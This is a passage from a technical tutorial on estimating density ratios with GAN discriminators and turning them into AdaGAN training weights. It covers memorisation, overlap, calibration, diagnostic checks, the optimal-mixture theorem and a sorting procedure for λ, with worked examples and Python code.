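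The better reasons to train a new discriminator come from how GANs work. A GAN's discriminator trains against a generator that changes at every step, so its outputs partly reflect earlier versions of the generator. Averaging its scores over many training steps, which a later section describes, partly reduces this effect. The penalties that stabilise GAN training also push the discriminator's outputs closer together. If the GAN used a hinge or Wasserstein loss, no formula converts the outputs to density ratios. The discriminator has also seen every training image many times, which is a problem when those are the images to score.

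Reusing the GAN's own discriminator also stops working after the first round. In the second round, AdaGAN needs the ratio of the original data to the mixture of all models so far, but the second GAN's discriminator learned to compare the *reweighted* data with the second generator alone.

In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) wanted to discard a GAN's worse samples by keeping each sample with probability r(x)/M, where M is the largest ratio. To estimate r(x), they continued training the GAN's discriminator and used a validation set to decide when to stop. For one GAN, which used the hinge loss, they added a layer on top of the discriminator and trained that layer with the logistic loss on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images.

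Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, froze the generative model and trained a new classifier from scratch. Each round requires drawing samples and training one classifier. In a one-dimensional test, they fitted a single bell curve to data from a mixture of two, then trained a network with 100 hidden units to tell the data from the bell curve's samples. The network's probabilities were visibly wrong when it had few training examples, but approached the correct values with more.

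You can put error bars on a ratio with the same test by repeatedly drawing fresh samples from the model, resampling the real data with replacement, and retraining the classifier. Grover and colleagues did this 1,000 times, which is practical only for a tiny network, but even five repeats will show whether a giraffe's ratio is 4 ± 1 or 4 ± 40. The spread doesn't reveal errors that all the repeats share.

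For reweighting, a new classifier is the better choice unless the model is so expensive to sample from that the cost matters.

### When the discriminator memorises the training set

The generator can produce unlimited examples, but the training set is finite, so a large enough network can memorise the real images and score everything else as generated. Azadi and colleagues point out that a discriminator fully optimised on a finite dataset would be nonzero only on a set of measure zero, namely the training images. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* describes the same failure in networks that output the ratio directly, which learn to give every generated image a ratio near zero, however realistic, and every real image a very large one.

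The effect on the training weights is easy to miss. AdaGAN's weight, which the next section derives, is a constant minus a multiple of 1/r, or zero if that comes out negative. A weight of 1 means that the example appears as often as in ordinary training. Here are the weights for the three kinds of picture with β = ½, first from a perfect discriminator and then from one that has memorised the training set:

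| Kind | Perfect D | Weight | Memorised D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.999 | 1.001 |
| Giraffes | 0.8 | 1.53 | 0.9999 | 1.001 |
| Cats | 0.2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.991 |

With D near 1 everywhere, 1/r = (1 − D)/D is near 0 everywhere, leaving only the constant, so the weights are uniform to within one per cent. The second model trains on effectively the original data, without any error or warning, and probably misses the giraffes again. A trainer could easily conclude that reweighting doesn't work, even though the data was effectively never reweighted.

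A rule that weights examples in proportion to r fails more visibly. The memorised ratios are 999, 9,999 and 99, so giraffes get about 100 times the weight of cats, when the correct factor is 16. These ratios depend mostly on how firmly the network has memorised each image.

The training loss can hint at overfitting. In the example, real and generated dogs are identical, so even a perfect discriminator has an average logistic loss of 0.597 per example, against 0.693 for pure guessing. A training loss of 0.01 therefore means the discriminator has overfit. On real data the best possible loss is unknown, but a training loss far below the held-out loss is also a sign of overfitting.

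*Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* computes density ratios for the real images used in training and for held-out real images, then compares the two sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The statistic is small if the network hasn't overfitted. If the network has memorised its training images, almost all the training ratios are huge and most of the held-out ones are not, so the statistic approaches 1. The paper uses the statistic to choose the strength of a penalty that pushes the average ratio over generated images towards 1. In a network that has memorised, that average is near 0.

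The penalty works only with a suitable loss. The usual squared loss for ratio networks, which is the Pearson loss up to a constant and a factor of two, has no lower limit on a finite sample. The network can keep lowering it by raising its output on the real images, and no penalty on the generated images can outweigh that. The paper therefore introduces the softplus loss, which cannot fall below −1 − log 2. The logistic loss cannot fall below 0, but memorising can still lower it.

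The most reliable remedy for overfitting is to score each real example with a discriminator that was not trained on it. The real training set is split into five parts, and each of five discriminators trains on four parts plus fresh generated samples, then scores only the remaining part. This requires five training runs instead of one. The discriminators' outputs may differ slightly in scale, so it is best to recalibrate each discriminator before pooling the ratios.

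The generative model was also fitted to the training images and may have memorised some of them, which would make them look overproduced and their ratios too low. One can test for this by holding out a few real images from the training of both the model and every discriminator. If their ratios are higher than those of the training images, the model has overfitted.

Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out examples stops falling. This takes less compute, but the discriminator still scores images it was trained on, and it may have memorised the most unusual ones before the average held-out loss stops falling. Those are often the rare examples that the trainer wants to upweight. Azadi and colleagues admit that their best argument for using an imperfect discriminator is that it works in their experiments. They suspect that a regularised network is further from the theoretical optimum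 but overfits the finite sample less.

A small network that takes its input from a pretrained image encoder has less capacity to memorise. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* trains a ResNet-34 image classifier on labelled images, then estimates the ratio with a five-layer network that sees only the classifier's features. The paper argues for keeping the ratio network small because its error bound grows with that network's complexity.

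The density ratio is the same for features as for images if the map φ from an image x to its features y is one-to-one and smooth. The density of the data at x then equals the density of its features at y times a factor that depends only on φ. The model's density has the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio. To make such a map plausible, the paper gives its ResNet-34 an extra layer whose output has as many numbers as the image.

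Ordinary encoders compress, so many images share the same features. The feature-space ratio is then the average of r over the model's samples with those features. If an encoder gives giraffes and dogs the same features, both get (0.5 + 0.4)/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.5, where the correct ratios are 4 and 1. The choice of encoder therefore determines which missing modes the method can find. In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020), Pampari and Ermon estimate ratios on features trained to make the two datasets look alike. That suits their purpose, adapting a classifier to new data, but here it would erase the difference that the trainer wants to measure.

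### When the data and the model barely overlap

A discriminator that hasn't memorised anything can still be almost certain about every image. Grover and colleagues note that generated images often contain artifacts that let a classifier make highly confident predictions. In their experiments with handwritten characters, the classifier ranked some reasonable-looking generated characters last, possibly because of details such as a tiny, disconnected, blurry speck. When no real image has the artifact, every real image gets D near 1, including those the discriminator has never seen, so the weights are uniform again and cross-scoring doesn't help. The discriminator is right in a sense, since the model never produces an image exactly like a real one, but the trainer can't use its output to find out whether the model generates too few images of a particular subject, such as giraffes.

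Azadi and colleagues computed the acceptance probability r(x)/M for 20,000 images from a GAN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The probability was below 0.0001 for 98.9% of them, so nearly every image had an estimated ratio less than a ten-thousandth of the largest one.

Two bell curves show why samples can't settle such ratios. Let the model be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the data be the same curve shifted to mean μ. Then log r(x) = μx − μ²/2, and everything else follows by calculation:

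| Shift μ | KL(p‖q) | E_q[r²] | Model samples above μ, out of 10,000 | AUC of a perfect discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1,587 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 55 | 228 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,103 | 13 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.9 million | 0.3 | 0.998 |

Half of the real data lies above μ. At a shift of 4, a sample of 10,000 from the model will most likely contain no points above μ, so the discriminator has to extrapolate the ratio for half of the real examples, and the result depends on the shape of its own function. The last column, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random real example gets a higher score than a random generated one. It is 0.5 when the two are indistinguishable and 1 when they don't overlap. The AUC is easy to measure on held-out data, so it is a convenient gauge of overlap.

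Kitazawa's error bound from the previous section grows with the square root of E_q[r²]. Pampari and Ermon use a related result that bounds the variance of ratio-weighted averages by a Rényi divergence, another measure of difference between distributions. In its simplest case, this divergence is E_q[r²]. For the bell curves, E_q[r²] equals e^(μ²). At a shift of 2, 10,000 model samples weighted by r have an effective sample size of about 10,000/55 ≈ 180, meaning they are equivalent to about 180 equally weighted samples. At a shift of 4, the effective sample size is less than one, so even exact ratios would be of little use.

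Moving to a feature space helps with both overlap and memorising, because compressing images cannot increase an f-divergence between their distributions. Three other remedies adjust the ratio directly.

**Adding noise.** Azadi and colleagues mention that adding low-variance Gaussian noise gives the data and the model support everywhere. This can make a large difference on a popular GAN test, a grid of 25 Gaussians spaced one unit apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The KL divergence between two neighbours is 1/(2 × 0.05²) = 200, so if a model missed one of the Gaussians, the density ratio there would be too large to measure from samples. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both real and generated examples cuts the divergence to about 2. The discriminator then estimates the ratio of the blurred distributions, which loses details finer than the noise.

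**Bridging the gap in steps.** A ratio between distant distributions is a product of ratios between closer ones:

p/q = (p/m₃) × (m₃/m₂) × (m₂/m₁) × (m₁/q).

For a shift of 4, a trainer can use bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3 as m₁, m₂ and m₃, and train one discriminator for each of the four neighbouring pairs. Each pair differs by a shift of 1, so its E[r²] is 2.7 instead of 8.9 million. The correct raw outputs are x − 0.5, x − 1.5, x − 2.5 and x − 3.5, and their sum is 4x − 8, the log-ratio of the whole gap. For images, the trainer could make the intermediate samples by blending real and generated images in growing proportions, preferably by blending their features, because blending the pixels of two photographs gives an image that resembles neither.

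The method needs one discriminator per step, and errors in the log-ratio add up. If each of the four is off by 0.1 in the same direction, the final ratio is off by a factor of e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. The first discriminator also has to extrapolate, because it trains on examples around 0 and 1 but scores real examples around 4. A straight line extrapolates perfectly in this example, but a neural network trained on images is not guaranteed to. Bridging therefore replaces one impossible estimate with several that are easier to learn but partly extrapolated.

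*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* uses the relative ratio from the previous section with α = ½, so ρ = 2r/(r + 1) lies between 0 and 2. The paper compared ρ with the plain ratio on two normal distributions as it moved them apart, using 1,000 draws from each and a small four-layer network. With the means 8 apart, the squared Hellinger distance should have been almost exactly 1, its maximum. The estimate from the plain ratio was still far from 1, while the estimate from the relative ratio was almost exactly at its own maximum of 0.293. For the plain ratio, the paper's convergence proofs also need to assume an upper bound, which ρ has by construction.

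Even the relative ratio had errors in regions with little data, and these errors depended on the network's final activation function. The main limitation is that converting the relative ratio ρ to the ordinary ratio r removes the bound. Since r = ρ/(2 − ρ), raising ρ from 1.98 to 1.99 raises r from 99 to 199. The relative ratio therefore helps methods that can use it directly or that, like AdaGAN, need only 1/r.

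Separate histograms of ρ for the real and generated examples also give a quick check. In the running example, ρ is 1.6 for giraffes, 1 for dogs and 0.4 for cats. Real examples clustered near 2 belong to missing modes, and generated examples near 0 don't occur in the data. If *all* the real examples are near 2 and all the generated ones near 0, the discriminator has either memorised the training examples or found too little overlap, and reweighting will do nothing. Held-out examples distinguish these two cases, because their histograms match those of the training examples only if the problem is overlap.

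### Calibration

A discriminator is calibrated if 70% of the examples that it scores 0.7 are real, and likewise for every other score. A reliability diagram shows whether this holds. It uses real and generated examples that the discriminator did not train on, in the same proportions as in its loss, grouped into bins by score. The diagram plots the share of real examples in each bin against the bin's average score, and a calibrated discriminator follows the diagonal. Pampari and Ermon also describe the expected calibration error, which summarizes the diagram as the average gap between score and share, weighting each bin by its number of examples.

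Suppose an overconfident discriminator gives D = 0.99 for giraffes, 0.01 for cats and 0.5 for dogs. A held-out set of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated pictures contains 400 real giraffes and 100 generated ones, so only 80% of the pictures scored 0.99 are real. The expected calibration error is only 0.095, but the estimated ratio for giraffes is 99 instead of 4.

*Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* (Turner, Hung and colleagues, 2019) uses a quicker test. It adds up the differences between the labels (1 for real, 0 for generated) and the scores, then divides by the square root of the sum of D(1 − D). For a calibrated discriminator, the result Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 2 or below −2 is evidence of miscalibration. If the average score on the 2,000 pictures were 0.53 and D(1 − D) averaged 0.2, Z would be (1,000 − 1,060)/20 = −3. The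 test can miss errors that cancel. The overconfident discriminator has a Z of 0 because its error of −95 on giraffes cancels its error of +95 on cats, as the diagram shows.

Ten bins of equal width in the score are too coarse for large ratios, because the last bin covers scores from 0.9 to 1, and so every ratio from 9 to infinity. Bins of equal width in the raw output V separate large ratios much better, but checking those ratios still takes a lot of held-out data. Among examples with a true ratio of 100, about 1% are generated. A thousand held-out examples with that score would include about 10 generated ones, give or take 3, which is enough to estimate the ratio to within about a third. With only a hundred examples, there would typically be one generated example or none, too few to distinguish a ratio of 50 from one of 300.

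If the discriminator is poorly calibrated, the trainer can recalibrate it by fitting a function that maps its scores to probabilities. Turner and colleagues set aside a calibration set, for example 10% of the training data, with as many generated examples as real ones, and tried three kinds of function.

- Logistic regression, also called Platt scaling, replaces V with aV + b, so the corrected log-ratio is a straight-line function of the old one. For the overconfident discriminator, a = 0.30 and b = 0 turn the giraffes' 99 back into 4.
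- Isotonic regression fits any function that never decreases. It is the most flexible of the three, but if the highest scores in the calibration set all belong to real examples, it assigns them probability 1, and the ratio is infinite. Anyone using r directly needs to cap it.
- Beta regression has three parameters and can stretch high and low scores by different amounts.

Turner and colleagues wanted to draw better samples from a finished GAN. Their method runs a chain of 640 steps. At each step the generator proposes a new image, which replaces the current one with probability r(new)/r(current), or for certain if that is above 1. Wrong ratios therefore keep the wrong images. They measured quality by the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and finds many classes among them. With DCGAN, an early GAN for images, the scores were:

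| Data | GAN alone | With uncalibrated ratios | With calibrated ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.88 | 3.11 | 3.38 |
| CelebA | 2.33 | 2.68 | 3.11 |

Calibration accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement on both datasets, and isotonic regression was slightly better than the alternatives. The generators were weak by later standards (real CIFAR-10 images have an Inception score of about 11). The Inception score measures the samples, so it is only indirect evidence about the ratios.

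Grover and colleagues, by contrast, found that all their classifiers were well calibrated without correction when checked on held-out examples in ten bins. They suggest that separating real from generated images doesn't take the elaborate architectures and training tricks that upset calibration in classifiers with many classes. The two findings are compatible because Turner and colleagues corrected discriminators that came out of GAN training, while Grover and colleagues trained new classifiers against a fixed model. Most likely, a new classifier often needs no recalibration and a reused discriminator usually does. A calibration plot takes little effort, so it is worth checking either kind.

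A classifier's calibration also holds only for the mix of examples used to measure it. Pampari and Ermon calibrated a classifier on one synthetic dataset and applied it to another with a different distribution of inputs. Nearly 100% of the points it scored between 0.7 and 0.8 in the second dataset were positive. A calibration from the first round of reweighting therefore can't be relied on in the second, because the mixture has changed.

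### Why calibration is necessary but not enough

Among the examples to which a calibrated discriminator gives score d, a share d are real, so d/(1 − d) is the true ratio of data to model for that group as a whole, though not necessarily for each example in it. If the discriminator is not calibrated, the ratio is wrong even for the group. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2020), which uses ratios to correct for biased training data, calls calibration a "necessary (but insufficient)" check.

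Calibration is not sufficient for accurate density ratios, because examples with the same score may have very different true ratios. Suppose a discriminator can't tell giraffes from dogs and scores both at 0.6, and 60% of the pictures with that score are real. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it gives giraffes a ratio of 1.5 when their true ratio is 4. If half of all the pictures are real, a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every picture is also perfectly calibrated.

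Recalibration can't fix a discriminator that gives the same score to examples with different density ratios, because it also gives those examples the same new score. To recover the ratio r, the original scores must put all the examples in the right order of r. Turner and colleagues argue that the original probabilities can be wrong as long as the boundary between real and fake is right, but a correct boundary doesn't guarantee the right order. The same limit applies to a Wasserstein critic. Turner and colleagues calibrated one to get probabilities, which gives the correct average ratio for each score, but examples with the same score can still have very different ratios.

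### Averages that should equal 1

The previous section used the average of r over the model's samples, which should be 1, to catch conversion errors. When the model can never produce part of the data, the average falls below 1 by the share of the data that is missing. If the model makes cats instead of giraffes, r is 1 for dogs and 0.2 for cats, and the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is below 1 by the giraffes' 0.4 share of the data. Likewise, the average of 1/r over real examples is 1 minus the share of the model's samples that could never occur in the data. So both averages should be at or just below 1, and anything well above 1 is an error.

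Grover and colleagues add a check on whether the ratios are any use. Multiply the model's density by the estimated ratio r̂ and rescale the result so that it adds up to one. The new distribution is closer to the data, in the sense of a smaller KL(p‖q), by exactly

E_p[log r̂] − log E_q[r̂].

If this is negative, the ratios make the model worse. (The paper gives this as the change in the divergence, which is a sign error, but the conditions it derives are correct.) It follows that for the ratios to improve the model, r̂ and log r̂ must each average higher over real examples than over generated ones, which is quick to test.

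Here are all three numbers for discriminators in the running example:

| Discriminator | Average of r̂ over model samples | Average of 1/r̂ over real examples | Reduction in KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 0.416 |
| Cannot tell giraffes from dogs | 1 | 1 | 0.226 |
| Outputs 0.5 for everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 10.4 | 10.4 | −0.96 |
| Ratio inverted by mistake | 2.1 | 2.1 | −1.17 |

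The averages detect the last two at once, but not the two that lump examples together, for the same reason that calibration doesn't. The reduction in KL(p‖q) does distinguish them, but only by comparison, because on real data nobody knows the value for a perfect discriminator. Among discriminators that pass the other checks, the one with the largest reduction on held-out examples is probably the best choice.

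Held-out examples matter here as well. If a discriminator has memorised its training examples, the averages of r̂ and 1/r̂ on those examples are both near 0, which immediately reveals the memorisation. However, the apparent reduction in KL(p‖q) on the same examples is enormous.

Poor overlap weakens the first check. For the two bell curves, the average of the *exact* ratio over 10,000 model samples has a standard error of 0.013 at a shift of 1, 0.07 at 2, 0.9 at 3 and 30 at 4. At a shift of 4, the sample has an even chance of containing nothing above 3.81, and in that case the average is only about 0.42. So a low average could mean that the model is missing modes, the discriminator is bad, or the sample is too small.

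### A trial with a known answer

None of these checks can show that the ratio is right for a particular image. To find out how accurate the estimates are, the trainer needs a problem with a known answer, and two bell curves are the easiest one. Draw 10,000 "real" numbers from a normal distribution with mean 1 and 10,000 "generated" numbers from one with mean 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then run the same training code, conversion formula and checks as for the real task. The correct raw output for the logistic loss is V = x − 0.5:

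| x | Correct V | Correct D | Correct r |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 12.18 |

Plot the estimated log-ratio against x and compare it with a line of slope 1 that crosses zero at x = 0.5. Most mistakes leave a recognisable pattern:

- A slope of −1 means that somebody has swapped the labels or inverted the ratio.
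- The right slope with a line 2.3 too low means ten generated examples per real one and no correction for it, since log 10 = 2.3.
- A slope of ½ means that the discriminator used the squared Hellinger loss and the conversion used e^V instead of e^(2V).
- A curve that follows the line in the middle and flattens at the ends means too little data there, or too strong a penalty on the network.

A one-dimensional trial tests the code but gives little information about accuracy on images. A closer trial uses vectors as long as the image features, with the mean shifted along a random direction until a perfect discriminator would have the same AUC as the image discriminator has on held-out data. By the table of shifts above, an AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a shift of 2. The correct log-ratio is the inner product of the shift and x, minus half the squared length of the shift. The average error of the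 estimated log-ratio on the vectors that stand in for real images is a rough estimate of the error to expect on real images. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the true log-ratio here is linear, which is about the easiest function for a network to learn.

Real pictures can provide a harder test. Choi and colleagues built a biased dataset and a reference dataset from the same collection of celebrity faces, with different proportions of attributes such as gender and hair colour. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart and confirmed that, on average, the underrepresented groups got larger ratios. A trainer can do the same with any labelled data. For example, a trainer could split the animal pictures into two halves and delete three quarters of the giraffes from one, leaving it with 71% dogs, 14% giraffes and 14% cats. With the intact half as the "data" and the depleted half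 as the "model", the correct ratio is 2.8 for every giraffe and 0.7 for every dog and cat.

If the estimates for giraffes average 1.3, the discriminator is underestimating the ratio for missing modes and is likely to do the same on the real task. Every dog should get the same estimate, so the spread among the dogs shows how much noise the method adds. The trial can't reproduce the artifacts of generated images, so a discriminator that passes may still have the overlap problem on the model's own samples.

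## Computing training weights for the next model

Once the ratios are reliable, a trainer then chooses the mixture weight β (step 6) and converts the ratios into training weights (step 7). AdaGAN gives an exact formula for the weights at any given β. Choosing β takes more judgement and is easier to discuss after the formula.

### The ideal new model

The current model, with density q, stays as it is and will supply a share 1 − β of the samples. A new model, with density n, will supply the remaining share β. The combined model then has density

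m(x) = (1 − β)q(x) + βn(x),

and the trainer wants the n that brings m as close as possible to the data density p.

Tolstikhin and colleagues point out that training the new generator directly on this goal, with a discriminator that compares real pictures with samples from m, gets harder as β shrinks. Only a fraction β of the samples from m come from the new generator, so its mistakes are hard to detect among the samples from the older models, which are fixed. The researchers therefore work out the ideal n first and then train an ordinary GAN on data that follow it.

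The obvious candidate comes from setting m equal to p and solving for n, which gives (p − (1 − β)q)/β: the data minus what the old model already supplies, scaled up to a full distribution. With β = ½, the running example gives:

| Kind | Data, p | Already supplied, (1 − β)q | Still needed | Divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Giraffes | 40% | 5% | 35% | 70% |
| Cats | 10% | 20% | −10% | −20% |

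The last column adds up to 100%, but no model can produce −20% cats. The old model alone puts twice as many cats into the mixture as the data contain, and adding another model cannot take them out. The best the new model can do is produce no cats at all. Cutting the negative entry to zero leaves 120%, however, so something has to shrink. AdaGAN's Theorem 1 says what:

n*(x) = (1/β) · max(0, λp(x) − (1 − β)q(x)).

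The factor λ scales down the data's share so that n* adds up to one. It is unrelated to the λ in the conversion formulas, which is the number of generated examples per real one. In the example λ is 8/9, so the new model should produce 39% dogs, 61% giraffes and no cats. The combined model then produces 44% dogs, 36% giraffes and 20% cats.

λ also has a direct meaning. Adding the old model's part to βn* gives

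m(x) = max(λp(x), (1 − β)q(x)),

so every kind of example ends up with the same fraction λ of its share in the data, unless the old model already supplied more than that. Dogs end at 44.4/50 and giraffes at 35.6/40, both 8/9. The surplus cats take up the rest.

λ always lies between β and 1. It equals 1, and the combined model matches the data exactly, if the old model's reduced share exceeds the data's nowhere, which means r ≥ 1 − β for every x. Cats have r = ¼, so this takes β = ¾, at which point the new model should produce half dogs and half giraffes. At the other extreme, if the old model never produces anything found in the data, λ equals β and n* is simply p. The trainer should then start again with the original data.

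How much better is n* than simpler choices? With β = ½, these are the divergences between the data and the combined model, for new models that reproduce their targets perfectly:

| Target for the new model | KL(p‖m) | KL(m‖p) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No new model) | 0.416 | 0.416 | 0.096 |
| Giraffes only | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.036 |
| The original data | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.025 |
| n* | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.010 |

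Deleting the cats and dogs by hand gives the giraffes-only row, which overshoots by making giraffes 55% of the combined model's output. The exact value of λ matters less here. If the trainer sets the cats to zero and divides the rest by 1.2, the new model gets 42% dogs and 58% giraffes, and KL(p‖m) is only about 1.5% higher than the optimum. At β = 0.2 the same shortcut leaves it 13% higher, because the best target is then giraffes alone and a quarter of the new model's output is still dogs.

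### Why every f-divergence has the same answer

n* came out best in all three columns, and Theorem 1 says it would in any other column too. Tolstikhin and colleagues call this surprising, but a short argument makes it plausible.

Let u(x) = m(x)/p(x), so that u(x) = ½ means the combined model produces x half as often as it appears in the data. Any f-divergence between p and m is the average over the data of φ(u(x)), where φ(u) = u f(1/u), which is convex because f is. If the new model produces slightly more of some x, the divergence changes at the rate φ′(u(x)). Since φ is convex, φ′ never decreases as u grows, so moving a few of the new model's samples from an x with higher u to one with lower u either lowers the divergence or leaves it unchanged.

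Once no such moves are left, every x that receives samples from the new model has the same u, and every x that receives none already has at least that much. This common value of u is λ, and n* is the only distribution that produces this pattern. The argument uses only the convexity of f, so n* doesn't depend on which convex f is chosen. The choice of f matters only earlier, when the trainer converts the discriminator's output into r.

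The theorem assumes that f is differentiable, which excludes the total variation distance. For that distance, n* is still a best answer but not the only one. Any new model that never pushes a kind above its share in the data does equally well. In the example, a new model that produces 30% dogs and 70% giraffes ties with n*.

Statisticians solved a similar problem long before GANs. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) describes a setting that Peter Huber introduced in 1965, in which a test must decide which of two distributions a sample came from, even though a share ε of the sample may be arbitrary contamination. A contaminated version of q has the form (1 − ε)q + εr, where r can be any distribution. This is AdaGAN's mixture with ε in place of β. The usual test multiplies likelihood ratios, so a few extreme values can make it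 unreliable. Huber showed that the best robust test clips the ratio at an upper and a lower threshold, and that the clipped ratio is the exact ratio between the two contaminated distributions that are hardest to tell apart.

An adversary who picks the contamination to make q look like p wants what the AdaGAN trainer wants. Dividing p by the combined density m gives

p/m = min(r/(1 − β), 1/λ),

the old ratio, rescaled and clipped from above. In Huber's problem the contamination affects both distributions, so the ratio is clipped from below as well. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) credits Huber and Volker Strassen with proving, about a decade after Huber's first result, that the hardest pair minimises all f-divergences at once, and *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) adds the condition that f be twice differentiable. The independence from f is therefore a feature of this kind of mixture and not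 a peculiarity of GANs.

Tolstikhin and colleagues also derive a second target, which leaves the data alone and scales up the old model's part until the result adds up to one:

(1/β) · max(0, p(x) − λ†(1 − β)q(x)), with λ† ≥ 1.

With β = ½, this weighting gives 33% dogs and 67% giraffes, which favours the missing kind slightly more, and KL(p‖m) is 0.039 instead of 0.037. The weighting minimises an upper bound on the divergence rather than the divergence, and it exists only if β exceeds the share of the data that the old model never produces. However, the mixture improves under a milder condition on how well the new model fits its target. The published algorithm uses Theorem 1 instead.

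### From the target to a weight for each example

The formula for n* contains two densities that nobody can compute. Taking p outside the brackets leaves only their ratio:

n*(x) = p(x) · (1/β) · max(0, λ − (1 − β)/r(x)).

So n* is the data distribution with each example reweighted, and the trainer can imitate it by drawing the training examples unevenly. In ordinary training each of the N examples has probability 1/N. In the next round, example i has probability

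w_i = (1/(Nβ)) · max(0, λ − (1 − β)/r_i).

With a logistic discriminator, 1/r_i is (1 − D)/D, or e^(−V).

Even the example with the largest ratio gets at most λ/β times its ordinary weight, and λ is at most 1. With β = ½, that is at most a factor of two, so errors in the largest ratios hardly matter. The drawback is that a kind of example the model misses completely can only double its weight in the next training set.

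### Finding λ

λ has to make the weights add up to one, but the sum depends on which examples get a positive weight, and that depends on λ. Sorting resolves this. The procedure is:

1. Compute a_i = (1 − β)/r_i for every training example and sort the values from smallest to largest, so that the most underproduced examples come first.
2. Suppose that only the first k examples get a positive weight. The weights then add up to one if λ_k = (Nβ + a_1 + … + a_k)/k.
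3. Starting from k = 1, raise k until λ_k ≤ a_(k+1), which means that the next example would get a weight of zero, or until no examples are left. The λ_k at that point is λ.

Step 3 of the pseudocode in the AdaGAN preprint (Algorithm 2) is wrong. The loop continues while a_k ≥ λ_k, but λ_1 = Nβ + a_1 is always larger than a_1, so the loop never runs. The main text of both the preprint and the NeurIPS paper by Tolstikhin and colleagues gives the correct condition, a_k < λ ≤ a_(k+1).

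The error is easy to miss, since nothing crashes. λ comes out near Nβ, which for 50,000 pictures and β = ½ is about 25,000 instead of something below 1. The differences between the a_i vanish beside it, and once the sampling code rescales the weights to add up to one, they are almost perfectly uniform. The next model then trains on the original data, just as it would with a discriminator that had memorised the training set. To catch this, check that the weights add up to one *before* any rescaling and that λ is at most about 1. (Estimated ratios can push λ slightly above 1, but if it is far above, either the procedure or the ratios are wrong.)

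There is independent support for the corrected procedure, because the same calculation turns up elsewhere in optimisation. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, treat the problem of finding, for a given list of numbers, the closest list of non-negative numbers that adds up to one. Closeness here means the smallest sum of squared differences. The answer is to shift all the given numbers by the same amount and cut the negative ones to zero, with the shift chosen so that the rest add up to one. AdaGAN's weights are the answer for the list −a_i/(Nβ), with a shift of λ/(Nβ). Their proof shows that λ_k > a_k holds for every k up to the correct one and fails for every k after it. A program can therefore count how often the inequality holds and needs no loop. In Python, with `V` holding the log-ratio of each training example:

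```
a = (1 - beta) * np.exp(-V)
s = np.sort(a)
lam = (N * beta + np.cumsum(s)) / np.arange(1, N + 1)
k = np.sum(lam > s)
w = np.maximum(lam[k - 1] - a, 0) / (N * beta)
```

Sorting is the slowest part, and it takes well under a second for a million examples.

The link to projection also shows what β trades off. Expanding the squared differences shows that AdaGAN's weights minimise

½ Σ w_i² + ((1 − β)/(Nβ)) Σ w_i/r_i.

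The first sum is small when the weights are nearly equal, and the second is small when most of the weight is on underproduced examples. A small β gives the second sum more influence, so the weights concentrate on those examples.

### Effective sample size

The first sum determines the effective sample size from the previous section, whose general formula is (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i². Since AdaGAN's weights add up to one, this simplifies to 1/Σ w_i². It equals N for uniform weights and 1 if a single example has all the weight. It never falls when β rises, and no other set of weights with the same average of 1/r gives a larger effective sample size. Survey statisticians use the same quantity in Kish's design effect, which is N divided by the effective sample size. The Python package balance, which corrects biased survey samples, includes the design effect in its standard summaries.

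If no example gets a weight of zero, the effective sample size has a simple formula:

N / (1 + ((1 − β)/β)² · Var(1/r)),

where Var(1/r) is the variance of 1/r over the training examples. The factor ((1 − β)/β)² is 1 at β = ½, 16 at β = 0.2 and 81 at β = 0.1, so the effective sample size can collapse quickly as β falls.

### An example with ten pictures

Suppose the training set has eight pictures of cats and dogs, each with D = 0.45, and two of giraffes, each with D = 0.95. The cats and dogs have r = 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, so the model slightly overproduces them. The giraffes have r = 0.95/0.05 = 19. The average of 1/r over the ten pictures is 0.988, just below 1, as it should be.

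With β = ½, a is 0.026 for each of the two giraffes and 0.611 for each of the other eight pictures, and Nβ is 5. If only one giraffe gets a positive weight, λ₁ = 5.03, which is above the next value of a, 0.026. With both giraffes, λ₂ = (5 + 0.053)/2 = 2.53, which is above the next value, 0.611. Adding the other pictures one at a time lowers λ_k to 1.89, then 1.57, and finally 0.994 at k = 10. This is still above 0.611, so all ten pictures get a positive weight and λ = 0.994. Each giraffe gets (0.994 − 0.026)/5 = 0.194 and each other picture gets (0.994 − 0.611)/5 = 0.077. The giraffes' share of the next training run rises from 20% to 39%.

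The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | λ | Weight of each giraffe | Weight of each other picture | Giraffes' share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.194 | 0.077 | 39% | 8.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.992 | 0.318 | 0.045 | 64% | 4.6 |
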